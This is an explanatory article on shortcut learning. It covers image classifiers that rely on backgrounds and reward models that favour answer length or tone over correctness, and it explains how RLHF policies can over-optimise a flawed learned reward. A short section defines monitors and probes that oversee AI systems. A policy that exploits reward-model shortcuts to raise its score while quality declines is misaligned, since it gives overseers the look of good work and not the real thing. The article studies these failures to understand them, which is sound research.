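# Shortcut learning from image backgrounds to reward models: what misclassified pictures predict about learned reward and oversight

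## Image classifiers, reward models and shortcuts: the basic ideas

Shortcut learning is the tendency of trained models to rely on features that merely accompanied the right answer in the training data. Many familiar cases come from image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cow" to a picture. In these cases, the label often depends on the background when it should depend on the object. A related worry concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's answers and so steer its training. The score may depend on an answer's length or tone when the developers meant it to measure correctness.

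A photograph of a cow on a beach illustrates the first problem. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) shows the top five labels that ClarifAI, a commercial image-labelling service, gave to pictures of cows. For a cow on an Alpine pasture, the labels included "cow", with a confidence of 0.99, as well as "pasture" and "grass". For a cow by the sea, the labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore", all with a confidence of 0.97 or higher, and none named an animal.

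*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the second problem, in which a reward model named URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored answers about Schrödinger's cat, the physics thought experiment. A one-sentence answer that correctly named quantum superposition scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement", which makes the sentence wrong, lowered the score to 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong sentence raised its score to 4.66, so the longer wrong answer scored higher than the correct one.

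These are illustrations, and the second is no longer typical. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data against length, marked long answers down, sometimes below short wrong ones. Length still affected the score in every model. Experiments on pictures can predict which mistakes a learned reward will contain and which repairs will work if the same features of training produce both the cow and the cat errors, but not if the errors are only superficially alike.

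### Training and testing a classifier

A classifier is a function with many adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, that turns a picture x into a probability for each possible label. Developers collect n pictures with their correct labels y and adjust the parameters to make the following quantity, the average cross-entropy loss, as small as they can:

L(θ) = −(1/n) Σ log p(y | x; θ)

The sum runs over the training pictures. A picture whose correct label gets a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1, and one whose correct label gets 0.1 adds about 2.3. Gradient descent lowers the loss in many small steps, each of which shifts the parameters in the direction that reduces it fastest. The following sections call this procedure "standard training", and textbooks call it empirical risk minimisation. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct label, regardless of which part of the picture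 that probability came from.

To check whether the classifier has learned anything general, developers randomly set aside some of the labelled pictures before training and measure its accuracy on them. This held-out test detects a model that has only memorized its training pictures, but not one that relies on the background, because the random split gives both sets the same backgrounds in the same proportions. If grass appears behind 95% of the cows in a collection and 5% of the other animals, the rule "answer cow if there is grass" scores 95% on both sets. If two rules disagree on a fraction ε of the inputs from some source, their accuracies on that source differ by at most ε. A rule that uses the animal and a rule that uses the grass can therefore score within a few points of each other, and a larger sample from the same source would only make the estimate of that gap more precise.

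The two rules give different answers under distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. Beery and colleagues built a data set to measure the effect, using pictures from camera traps, fixed cameras that are triggered when an animal passes. They trained a classifier on pictures taken at ten locations in the American Southwest on even days of the month. It mislabelled 19.06% of the animals in pictures from the same locations on odd days, and 41.04% in pictures from nine other locations in the region. The mix of species was similar in both sets, so a change in the animals probably does not explain the gap. Scenery explains only part of it. When the researchers cropped every picture to the animal, the error rates fell to 8.14% and 19.56%, but the second was still more than twice the first. Lighting, camera type and viewing angle also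 change with location, so other experiments are needed to measure the effect of the background alone.

### Cues, core features and shortcuts

A cue is any property of the input that a model can use to predict the label. The core feature is the property that the label is meant to track, such as the body of the cow or the correctness of an answer. A spurious feature is a cue that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't what the label is meant to track. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls core features "intended" features and spurious features "shortcut" features. It defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. A spurious feature in the data therefore makes a shortcut possible, but the model has a shortcut only if it learns a rule that relies on that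 feature.

Their demonstration uses 4,000 small pictures, half showing a star and half a moon. Every star sits in the top right or bottom left quarter, and every moon in the top left or bottom right. The researchers trained a plain neural network of three fully connected layers on these pictures until it labelled all of them correctly. They then tested it on 2,000 pictures with the shapes placed at random, and accuracy fell to 51.0%. A rule based only on location would be right half the time on this test, so the network used shape little, if at all. This kind of network can easily compute location, because a weighted sum of pixels is enough, with positive weights in two quarters and negative weights in the other two.

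Nothing in the training data marked location as the wrong answer. *Shortcuts*, a plain-language article about the work in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, describes both location and shape as valid solutions to the problem as the network received it. People expect the answer to be shape because they already assume that shape matters. A network's design can build in a similar assumption. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole picture and here averages the results, scored 100% on both the training pictures and the relocated ones.

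That perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the stars are larger than the moons, so counting white pixels also separates them, and moving the shapes doesn't change the count. The test rules out a location rule in the convolutional network, but ruling out a size rule would take a test with randomised sizes. A shifted test exposes only shortcuts whose spurious feature it changes, and someone has to think of that feature first.

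The rules available in this toy task differ in where they break down:

| Rule | Training pictures | New pictures from the same source | Pictures with shapes relocated |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Star" if any pixel is white | fails | fails | fails |
| Recall of individual training pictures | works | fails | fails |
| Location of the shape | works | works | fails |
| Shape | works | works | works |

The second row is overfitting, or memorised noise. As with a shortcut, the model has learned something other than the core feature, but an ordinary held-out test reveals overfitting and more data usually reduces it. A shortcut relies on a real regularity, present in both the training data and the held-out data. Geirhos and colleagues cite a classifier that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital,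 for example from a metal token on the scan, and used that hospital's pneumonia rate to predict the disease. The token predicted disease because pneumonia rates differed between hospitals, not because the sample was small.

An adversarial perturbation is a change to one input, often too small for a person to notice, that someone has computed to alter a particular model's answer. The cow on the beach, by contrast, was misclassified in an unaltered photo. The two kinds of failure overlap somewhat, because some perturbations work by altering faint patterns that do predict the label in ordinary pictures. For that reason, Geirhos and colleagues regard adversarial examples as at least partly a consequence of shortcut learning.

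A conflict test is a direct way to find out which cue a model relies on. It uses inputs where the spurious feature and the core feature point to different answers. In the photograph, the beach conflicts with the cow, and in the answers about Schrödinger's cat, length conflicts with correctness.

### A reward model is a classifier of pairs

Developers can write a program to check a sum, but not to check whether an answer is helpful. To train language models for qualities like helpfulness, they use reinforcement learning from human feedback. They start with a model that can already follow instructions, collect people's judgements of its responses, and train a reward model to predict those judgements. They then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the method as one part of a larger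 process today, alongside training on tasks with checkable answers.

The judgements usually take the form of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a response that a rater chose and one that the rater rejected. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, about 40 contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs. The reward model is typically a language model with its final layer replaced, so that it reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number, the score r.

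The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for the outcome of paired comparisons. It gives every item a positive strength p and sets the probability that a judge prefers A to B at p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). If each strength is written as p = exp(r), dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by exp(r(A)) gives

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

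Two answers with equal scores each have a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction. The long wrong answer about Schrödinger's cat scored 0.18 points above the short correct one, so the model predicts that about 54% of raters would choose the long answer.

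Training makes the observed choices as probable as possible. For a prompt x with chosen response c and rejected response d, the loss is

L = −log sigmoid(r(x, c) − r(x, d))

This is the cross-entropy loss of an ordinary classifier with two labels. If the two responses are A and B, in either order, the labels are "A is better" and "B is better". The model gives the first label probability sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) and the second label the remainder, sigmoid(r(B) − r(A)). Cross-entropy is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the rater's choice, which is the formula above. *Back to Basics* (2024) also describes a reward model as trained as a binary classifier. Standard training therefore applies to both the cow and the cat examples.

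Finding spurious features in a reward model differs from finding them in an image classifier because the reward model's loss contains only the gap between two scores. Anything that adds the same amount to both scores, such as the difficulty of the prompt, cancels out, so a property can serve as a cue only where the chosen and rejected responses differ in it. The counterpart of cows on grass is a set of pairs in which the chosen response is usually both more accurate and longer. A rule that scores length will then predict most of the choices.

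Developers test reward models much as they test classifiers, by the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. The InstructGPT researchers made the test somewhat harder by splitting their raters into five groups, training on four and testing on the fifth. Accuracy was 72.4% for raters in the training groups and 69.6% for new ones, while the raters agreed with one another in 72.6% of cases. The small drop is good evidence that the scores carry over to new people, but it reveals little about which features of a response determine its score. If both groups mostly chose longer responses, a model that scored responses by length would pass the test, whether length merely accompanied quality or the raters themselves overvalued it, an error called label bias.

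Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) explicitly extend the definition of a shortcut from image classifiers to reward models in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*. They divide the content of a prompt and response into the traits that people want and spurious attributes such as length, tone or flattery, and they assume that the true reward depends only on the wanted traits. A reward model has taken a shortcut if it ranks the chosen response first far less often when the spurious attributes no longer correlate with people's choices. The clean division is also an assumption, and a stronger one for text than for pictures, where a researcher can at least cut the animal out of the scene.

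### Training a policy against the score

The classifier's work ends with its label. A reward model's score goes on to shape another model, the policy, which is the language model that developers train to obtain high scores. In Lambert's account of the training loop, the policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm shifts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. A frozen copy of the policy from before this stage, here π₀, computes how probable it would have found the same text. The quantity to maximise combines the two:

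J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The first term is the average score of the policy's responses y to prompts x. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the policy often writes text that the starting model gives a low probability. The number β sets how strong the penalty is.

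The penalty is needed because the reward model is reliable only on outputs similar to those in its training data. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application to language models, states that one purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy within the range where the reward is valid. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) gives a similar reason, that the policy should not produce outputs too different from those the reward model was trained on. Both reasons concern distribution shift, which the policy itself causes here as it is trained. Lambert reports that most implementations still use the penalty as of 2026, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, bases its chapter on human feedback on the same combination of Bradley–Terry scores and a KL term.

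The objective has an exact solution. Under the best possible policy, the odds of writing response A rather than response B equal the odds under the starting model multiplied by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β). The long wrong answer scores 0.18 higher than the short right one, so with β at 0.1, a value picked for illustration, the odds shift towards the wrong answer by a factor of about six. With β at 0.02, the factor is about 8,000. Real training stops well short of this limit but shifts the odds in the same direction, so even when raters are almost evenly split between two answers, the policy can learn to favour one consistently. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the quality it stands for declines, which researchers call over-optimisation.

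The penalty also does not distinguish between good and bad reasons for a high score. It is large for text that the starting model would almost never produce, such as strings of odd characters, so it discourages the policy from writing nonsense. But the penalty on an extra clause of fluent, plausible padding is small, because the starting model might well have written it.

Some developers train the policy without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation fits the policy to the preference pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. It scores a response as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under the starting model. The pairs contain the same cues as before, so the policy can learn a rule that uses length directly from them.

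### Graders, monitors and probes

Reward models are one kind of learned overseer, a trained model that judges the behavior of other models. A grader is a language model that reads an answer, usually with written instructions on how to judge it, and returns a verdict. An early grader prompt, which Lambert reprints, already includes an instruction to ignore the length of the answers and the order in which they appear. A monitor is a model that follows an AI system's actions or written reasoning as it works and flags signs of misconduct. A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that takes another model's internal activity as input. Fein and colleagues use as their probe the direction from the average activity on examples without some property to the average on examples with it.

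## How far image classifiers depend on backgrounds

Researchers can measure how far a classifier relies on the background by pasting the same animal into different scenes. Any change in the classifier's prediction then comes from the new background or from the pasting itself. Such experiments quantify an effect that earlier work had mostly shown through examples.

### Two early cases

In a well-known example, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow. They hand-picked the 20 training photographs so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light area at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

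The researchers deliberately made this classifier bad to test whether people would notice. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were correct, one husky in snow was labeled a wolf, and one wolf without snow was labeled a husky. Ten students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned the snow or background as a possible cue. After the students saw which parts of each picture had driven the prediction, three trusted the classifier and 25 named the background. The experiment is good evidence that people can miss a shortcut even when they see the classifier's mistakes, but it is weak evidence about ordinary training, because snow predicted the label perfectly in the 20 training photographs.

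The same paper describes a text classifier that learned a shortcut nobody had planted. The classifier sorted newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism and got 94.0% of held-out posts right, though the data included header lines and authors' names that revealed the answer. On web pages about the same two subjects, it got 57.3% right. After the researchers removed many of these features and retrained it, held-out accuracy fell to 88.6% and accuracy on the web pages rose to 69.0%. A developer choosing between the two versions by held-out accuracy would therefore have picked the original, which did worse on the web pages.

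The camera-trap study by Beery and colleagues is closer to ordinary use than the wolf example, because no photographer chose the scenes. The cameras shoot short bursts, which give a classifier several chances to identify the same animal. Even when the researchers counted a burst as correct if any frame was correct, the error was 14.92% at familiar locations and 28.69% at new ones. But separating the effect of the scenery from that of lighting and camera requires edited pictures.

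### Recombined pictures: ImageNet-9

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes, and many standard image classifiers learned from it. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, grouped part of it into nine broad classes, among them dog, bird, insect, fish and vehicle. The result, ImageNet-9, has 5,045 training pictures and 450 test pictures per class. The researchers separated each object from its background with an automatic outlining program and recombined the parts:

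| Version | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed-Same | kept | from a random picture of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | kept | from a picture of a randomly chosen class |
| Mixed-Next | kept | from a picture of the next class in a fixed order |
| Only-FG | kept | black |
| Only-BG-T | covered with strips of the background | kept |

Their main measure, the background gap, is accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand. Pasting leaves rough edges in both versions, so the subtraction largely removes the effect of editing. The gap was 6 to 14 percentage points for models trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 points for models trained only on ImageNet pictures from the nine classes.

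An ordinary test reveals little about how much a classifier depends on backgrounds. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 96.2% on unedited pictures after training on all of ImageNet and 96.3% after training on the nine classes. But its background gap was 6.0 points after training on all of ImageNet and 14.3 points after training on the nine classes.

Xiao and colleagues could only partly explain the gap. Dividing the nine classes into 144 finer ones during training reduced it by 2.3 points. Increasing the training data from a quarter to four times the size of ImageNet-9 raised accuracy on every version but barely changed the gap, which is more consistent with a shortcut than with overfitting.

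Backgrounds alone carry a lot of information. Models trained only on pictures with the objects removed correctly classified about 40 to 50% of ordinary test pictures, compared with 11% for guessing.

The same paper reports that 87.5% of the foregrounds had at least one background that made the classifier answer with the background's class. The researchers searched for the worst background for each foreground, so this figure measures how vulnerable the classifier is, not how often backgrounds mislead it. Most insect backgrounds, for example, seldom made the classifier label another object an insect, but the most effective ones did so for up to 52% of other objects.

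The second figure, about 35%, is the share of pictures that the classifier labelled correctly in their original form but got wrong when the same object was on a random background. Some of these failures probably come from the editing, since moving objects onto other backgrounds of their own class already lowered the accuracy of the nine-class ResNet-50 by about six points. The original background rarely caused an error that disappeared on a random one. The background therefore mostly helps the classifier in ordinary photographs, but relying on it causes errors when the surroundings change.

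*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) still uses the recombined pictures to audit 24 ready-made classifiers, including recent transformer designs.

### Waterbirds and worst-group accuracy

ImageNet-9 tests for whatever correlations photographers happened to leave in ImageNet. In Waterbirds, a data set that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, the researchers chose the strength of the correlation themselves. They cut birds out of photographs sorted by species and labelled seabirds and waterfowl "waterbird" and all others "landbird". They then pasted each bird onto either water (an ocean or a lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). In the training set, 95% of each kind of bird has the matching background. The two labels and two backgrounds make four groups,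 and the 4,795 training pictures divide among them roughly as follows:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | about 1,060 | 56 |
| Landbird | about 180 | about 3,500 |

A rule that used only the background would score 95% on this mixture but misclassify every picture in the two mismatched groups. The researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the group where the model does worst. Their test set splits each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds, so it has enough mismatched pictures for a reliable estimate. They calculate average accuracy by weighting each group by its share of the training set.

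They took a ResNet-50 pretrained on other pictures and trained it in the standard way until it labelled every training picture correctly, including the 56 waterbirds on land. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%, when random guessing between the two labels would give 50%. The network had fitted the exceptions in the training set without learning a rule that worked on new ones.

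Worst-group accuracy depends heavily on the details of training. When the researchers stopped after a single pass through the data, average accuracy was 93.8% but worst-group accuracy was only 6.7%. With a strong penalty on large parameters, average accuracy was 95.7% and worst-group accuracy was 21.3%. The network that was stopped early behaves almost as if it used only the background, as expected if training finds the background first and fits the exceptions later. A worst-group figure from Waterbirds therefore reflects the training procedure as well as the model. It also depends on the 95% correlation between bird type and background, which the researchers chose.

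CLIP never trained on Waterbirds, so its results give a better idea of how strong the correlation is elsewhere. It learned from about 400 million captioned pictures and labels a picture by choosing the description that fits it best. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that CLIP correctly labelled 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of landbirds on land and 90.5% on water. Mismatched backgrounds lowered accuracy by 18.2 points for waterbirds and 8.6 for landbirds, so the association between bird and habitat was not just a product of the artificial training set.

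### From related to unrelated backgrounds

Both of these data sets treat a background as either matching or not, whereas *How Far Is Too Far?* (Bersch, Tran and Roig, 2026) grades the match on a scale. Its test set, ImageNet-OOC1k, combines 12,321 cut-out objects from 918 ImageNet classes with 1,137 scenes in which the original object has been removed and the hole filled. The main experiment tests 35 models, including convolutional networks, vision transformers and CLIP, on about 954,000 of these combinations.

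The scale comes from classifiers themselves. The last layer of a classifier holds one list of weights, a vector u, for each class, and classes that the network finds similar have vectors that point in similar directions. The distance between classes i and j is

D(i, j) = 1 − (u_i · u_j) / (|u_i| |u_j|)

which is 0 for vectors with the same direction and 1 for vectors at right angles. The researchers computed these distances in ten classifiers, put them on a common scale and averaged them. For each scene, they then ranked all object classes by their distance from the class that originally stood there.

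In all 35 models, accuracy fell steadily as the distance grew. It was 9 to 19 percentage points lower for the farthest 25 ranks than for the nearest 25, with a mean drop of 14.5. This comparison is fairer than one with the original photographs, because even the nearest combinations have undergone cutting, scaling and pasting.

Objects far along the scale might be harder to recognise for other reasons, such as smaller size or a ragged outline. Bersch and colleagues checked 18 such properties and found that none varied much with distance. When they adjusted for position, size, and the average difficulty of each background and cut-out, the mean drop shrank from 14.5 to 9.9 points but remained in every model. About a third of the raw effect may therefore reflect which objects appeared at which distance.

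The test may also be circular, because the researchers used classifiers to build the similarity scale on which they then tested classifiers. However, models from families that weren't used to build the scale still lost 13.3 points on average. The steady decline in accuracy depends on the kind of similarity. When the researchers ranked classes by their place in WordNet, a dictionary that organises words by meaning, accuracy fell and then rose again. The result concerns classes that networks separate by similar visual features, and the researchers have not compared their scale with people's judgements of similarity.

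The decline is also an average over scenes, and in 76 of the 260 scenes in the main experiment, accuracy tended to rise with distance. These were more often settings shaped by people, while the scenes that interfered most were largely natural. The researchers suggest that a forest creates stronger expectations about its contents than a room does, but they have not tested this.

The study also looked inside vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches (196 here) and compute a vector for each. Most of these models have a further vector that collects information from the patches, and the final labelling step uses that vector to classify the picture. The researchers instead applied this step to each patch separately, a method called the logit lens. They call an error "found-but-lost" if this method gave the correct class for at least 20 patches but the network as a whole gave another.

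Such cases made up 14.1% of all combinations for ViT-B/16, the model they studied most closely, or about a third of its errors. In 98.7% of these cases, the correct class was among the model's top five answers, usually second. A simple rule could correct some of them by swapping the first and second answers if their scores were close, the two classes were dissimilar, and the patches supporting the second answer were more tightly clustered than those supporting the first. The rule raised accuracy by 5.7 points, although the researchers chose its thresholds on the same pictures. The unchanged rule raised accuracy by only 0.9 to 1.9 points on four other transformers.

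So a wrong answer doesn't prove that the network failed to register the object, though it often did. Most of the extra failures at larger distances were errors in which few or no patches gave the correct class, while the found-but-lost share changed much less. Better use of what the network has already computed could therefore correct only part of the background effect.

### Models that answer questions about pictures

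Multimodal language models take pictures as well as text and reply in words. Their training data is much broader than ImageNet, and they are not trained on a fixed list of labels, so it was not obvious that they would have the same weakness. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested this on real photographs with nothing pasted in. For each object, a language model proposed things that often appear beside it, such as a road for a fire hydrant. An object detector then ranked photographs by how clearly they contained each proposed cue. The researchers took the 50 or 100 photographs at each end of the ranking and asked the multimodal model whether each one showed the object.

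An updated version of the study includes Qwen3.5-9B, a model from February 2026. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes, the results were as follows:

| Model | Finds the object: cue present | Finds the object: cue absent | Reports an absent object: cue present | Reports an absent object: cue absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | 95.3% | 80.1% | 13.5% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 96.9% | 86.4% | 6.8% | 0.3% |
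| Llama-3.2 | 95.0% | 80.0% | 18.1% | 3.8% |
| LLaVA-v1.6 | 95.6% | 79.6% | 21.8% | 2.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.0% | 67.6% | 11.2% | 1.4% |

Models miss objects when the cue is missing, and they report absent objects about five to 23 times as often when it is present. Language is probably not the only source of the problem. Hosseini and colleagues trained simple classifiers directly on the output of a model's image-processing part, and these classifiers had a gap similar to the roughly six points they had measured for Qwen2-VL on the same kind of pictures.

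These gaps are close to the worst case because, for each object and model, the method reports the cue with the largest effect among up to 32 candidates. A comparison with random rankings indicates that chance alone does not explain the gaps, but a typical cue would have a smaller effect than those in the table.

Whereas *SpurLens* starts with cues that a language model can think of, *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) starts with a model's mistakes. The researchers collected 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o, and then people, picked out the questions where a misleading association seemed to have caused the error. For instance, a model might answer that it is raining because someone in sunshine is holding an umbrella. For each candidate, the researchers generated ten pictures with the misleading feature and ten without. They kept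 the 124 cases in which the feature lowered accuracy by at least 30 points in at least one of three models.

All 15 models tested did worse than random guessing on the 124 original questions, scoring from 15.3% to 37.9% against 40.7% for guessing. But the questions were chosen because GPT-4o got them wrong, which largely explains its own 15.3% and also lowers the scores of models with similar weaknesses. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 50.0% on those with the misleading feature, against 85.5% on ordinary questions from the same sources. Backgrounds are only one part of this collection. Its two largest categories are objects that usually occur together and large, eye-catching objects that draw the answer away from the object in question.

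A newer benchmark, *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026), tests models on pictures with unusual combinations of objects. LLaVA-NeXT-8B, an older open model, named the object correctly in 19.05% of cases. But most models also scored only about 30% on questions about colour, so the pictures may be difficult for reasons other than the unusual combinations.

### Do better models rely on backgrounds less?

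Xiao and colleagues concluded that more accurate ImageNet models are less affected by a change of background. Changing the background lowered accuracy by 13.6 points in the weakest of their five ImageNet-trained models, which had 67.9% accuracy on ImageNet, and by 7.8 points in the strongest, which had 80.0%. But the more accurate models were also better at guessing the class from the background alone, so they were still extracting the spurious feature. Their ability to recognise the object had improved faster than their ability to use the background.

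Later results support this only in part. *From What to How* (2025) reports that larger versions of CLIP were consistently better at telling real members of a class from pictures that contain only a misleading cue. In ImageNet-OOC1k, the drop with distance was about 14 points for a small vision transformer and about 9 for a medium one, but the large version did no better than the medium one. In the SpuriVerse test, the Llama model with 90 billion parameters scored 38.1% on the generated pictures with misleading features, lower than the 42.6% scored by the model with 11 billion.

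Newer models show the same mixed pattern. Qwen3.5 had a smaller gap than Qwen2-VL in finding objects on COCO (10.5 points against 15.2), but a larger one on a selection of 100 ImageNet classes (13.8 against 6.7). Hosseini and colleagues warn that their figures do not support direct comparisons between models, partly because each model is tested on the cue that hurts it most. The safest reading is that the effect persists in a 2026 model. However, Qwen3.5-9B is small, and none of these studies covers the strongest systems of late 2026.

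A drop in accuracy is an imperfect measure of reliance on the background. CounterAnimal is a set of real photographs of animals in usual places and in unusual ones, such as polar bears on grass. *SwordBench* (2026) uses it to test methods against background bias. CLIP does worse on the unusual photographs, but *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) reports that a gap remains after researchers replace the background with grey and crop the picture to the animal, so the animals in the unusual photographs must themselves be harder to recognise. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes only a small fraction of CLIP's errors to the background and notes that accuracy also falls when a model confuses closely related classes. Studies that move the same cut-out between backgrounds avoid this problem, but their pictures are less natural.

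### When context is useful

Using the background isn't a mistake in itself. If the appearance of an object does not depend on its surroundings once the label is fixed, the rules of probability give the best way to combine the two:

odds of "cow" given both = odds of "cow" given the background × P(appearance | cow) / P(appearance | not a cow)

Suppose one in 100 animals photographed on beaches is a cow, so the background gives odds of 1 to 99 that an animal there is a cow. A blurred shape that is five times as likely to come from a cow as from another animal raises the odds to 5 to 99, and "not a cow" is still the better answer. A sharp view that is 10,000 times as likely to come from a cow raises them to about 100 to 1. An ideal observer uses the beach in both cases and still recognises the cow in the sharp view. It is a mistake to give the background so much weight that it overrides clear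 evidence, or to apply the odds from one place in another where they no longer hold.

People also rely on context. Beery and colleagues report that the biologists who labelled the camera-trap pictures looked at neighbouring frames when an animal was too hard to identify in one. Xiao and colleagues note that human vision uses surroundings, which may be necessary when an object is blurred or distorted. They still judge that their models depend on backgrounds more than people do, because people can recognise the objects in most ImageNet pictures without the backgrounds. That inference is reasonable, but they did not test it on people. According to the formula, even an ideal observer that had learned from ordinary photographs would lose some accuracy on recombined pictures, because some cut-outs are unclear and random backgrounds make the learned odds wrong.

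Removing context also hurts performance. In ImageNet-OOC1k, models scored 12 to 16 points lower on objects with a plain or noisy background than on the original photographs. Yang, Lee and colleagues trained a Qwen model on generated pictures with misleading features. Its accuracy on unfamiliar cases of the same kind rose from 35.2% to 78.4%, but its performance on ordinary questions fell by about 14%.

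A feature's measured effect alone cannot show whether the feature is spurious. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) look for features whose absence lowers a model's accuracy. Their method flags water for boats, and it could also flag the colour yellow for taxis, which they consider a legitimate part of the class even though some taxis are other colours. The measured effects can look the same in both cases, so the method relies on a person who knows the subject to decide which feature the label is meant to track.

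## Why training favours the easier cue

A spurious feature sometimes carries information about the label that the rest of the input lacks. Even the best possible predictor on the training data would use such a feature, so the data explain why a model relies on it. But models also rely on spurious features when the core feature determines the label completely and the shortcut adds nothing, so the explanation there has to lie in how models learn.

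A spurious feature can add information that the rest of the image lacks. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on the ink with which doctors had marked lesions they judged to be cancerous. A doctor may have based that judgement on something the photograph doesn't show, so a predictor has to use the ink to reach the lowest possible error on those photographs. That predictor will still fail in a clinic where the diagnosis is needed before anyone has marked the lesion.

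In Waterbirds, by contrast, the bird's body determines the label, so a rule that used only the body would be right on every training and test picture. This is only approximately true in practice, since some birds are small or unclear. Still, the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained relied heavily on the background.

### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separate two properties of a cue. Predictivity is how reliably the cue indicates the label in the training data. Availability is how easily a model can extract the cue from the input. To vary them independently, the researchers generated artificial data. Each example has a label y, either +1 or −1, and two hidden numbers, z_s for the potential shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred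 on μ for one label and −μ for the other. The predictivity of a feature is the probability that its sign matches the label:

ρ = P(sign(z) = y) = Φ(μ)

Here Φ(μ) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below μ, so a μ of 1.28 gives a predictivity of 90%. The generator then spreads both hidden numbers over the 100 inputs that the model receives:

x = α_s z_s w_s + α_c z_c w_c

w_s and w_c are random vectors of length 1, and the factors α set how strongly each feature appears in the input. A larger α makes a feature more available, as if the input repeated it or showed it at higher contrast. It adds no information about the label, because a classifier could divide it out.

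Both features are noisy, so even the best classifier relies partly on the shortcut. If the core feature is 90% predictive, the shortcut is 85% predictive and the two have a correlation of 0.6 within each class, the best classifier gives the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. Hermann and colleagues therefore define shortcut bias as a model's reliance on the shortcut minus the best classifier's reliance on it. They measure reliance by comparing the model's answers on a grid of 900 points with those of two simple rules, one using only the sign of the shortcut feature, z_s, and the other only the sign of the core feature, z_c.

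When both features were equally predictive, networks trained on 3,200 examples relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on the shortcut even when it was less predictive than the core feature. When the shortcut had 85% predictivity and 64 times the amplification of the core feature, networks with more layers were more biased toward it. The bias was also larger in networks with nonlinear units, which let a network compute more than weighted sums, than in linear networks with the same starting weights and data.

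The researchers then made pictures of a circle and a square, using the shapes' colours to encode the hidden numbers z_s and z_c. Availability was now the size of the shape in pixels. ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, relied too much on the larger shape, even when it was the less predictive one. Backgrounds usually fill more of a photograph than the object does, so size alone could explain some of the reliance on backgrounds found with ImageNet-9.

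"Availability" risks becoming a name for whatever a model happens to use. Hermann and colleagues first inferred that backgrounds in Waterbirds were more available by observing that networks used them more than the best classifier would. They also changed the pictures directly, and found that enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and removing the background's colour each raised accuracy on birds in mismatched scenes. These results are better evidence because the researchers chose the changes based on what should make a background easier to use.

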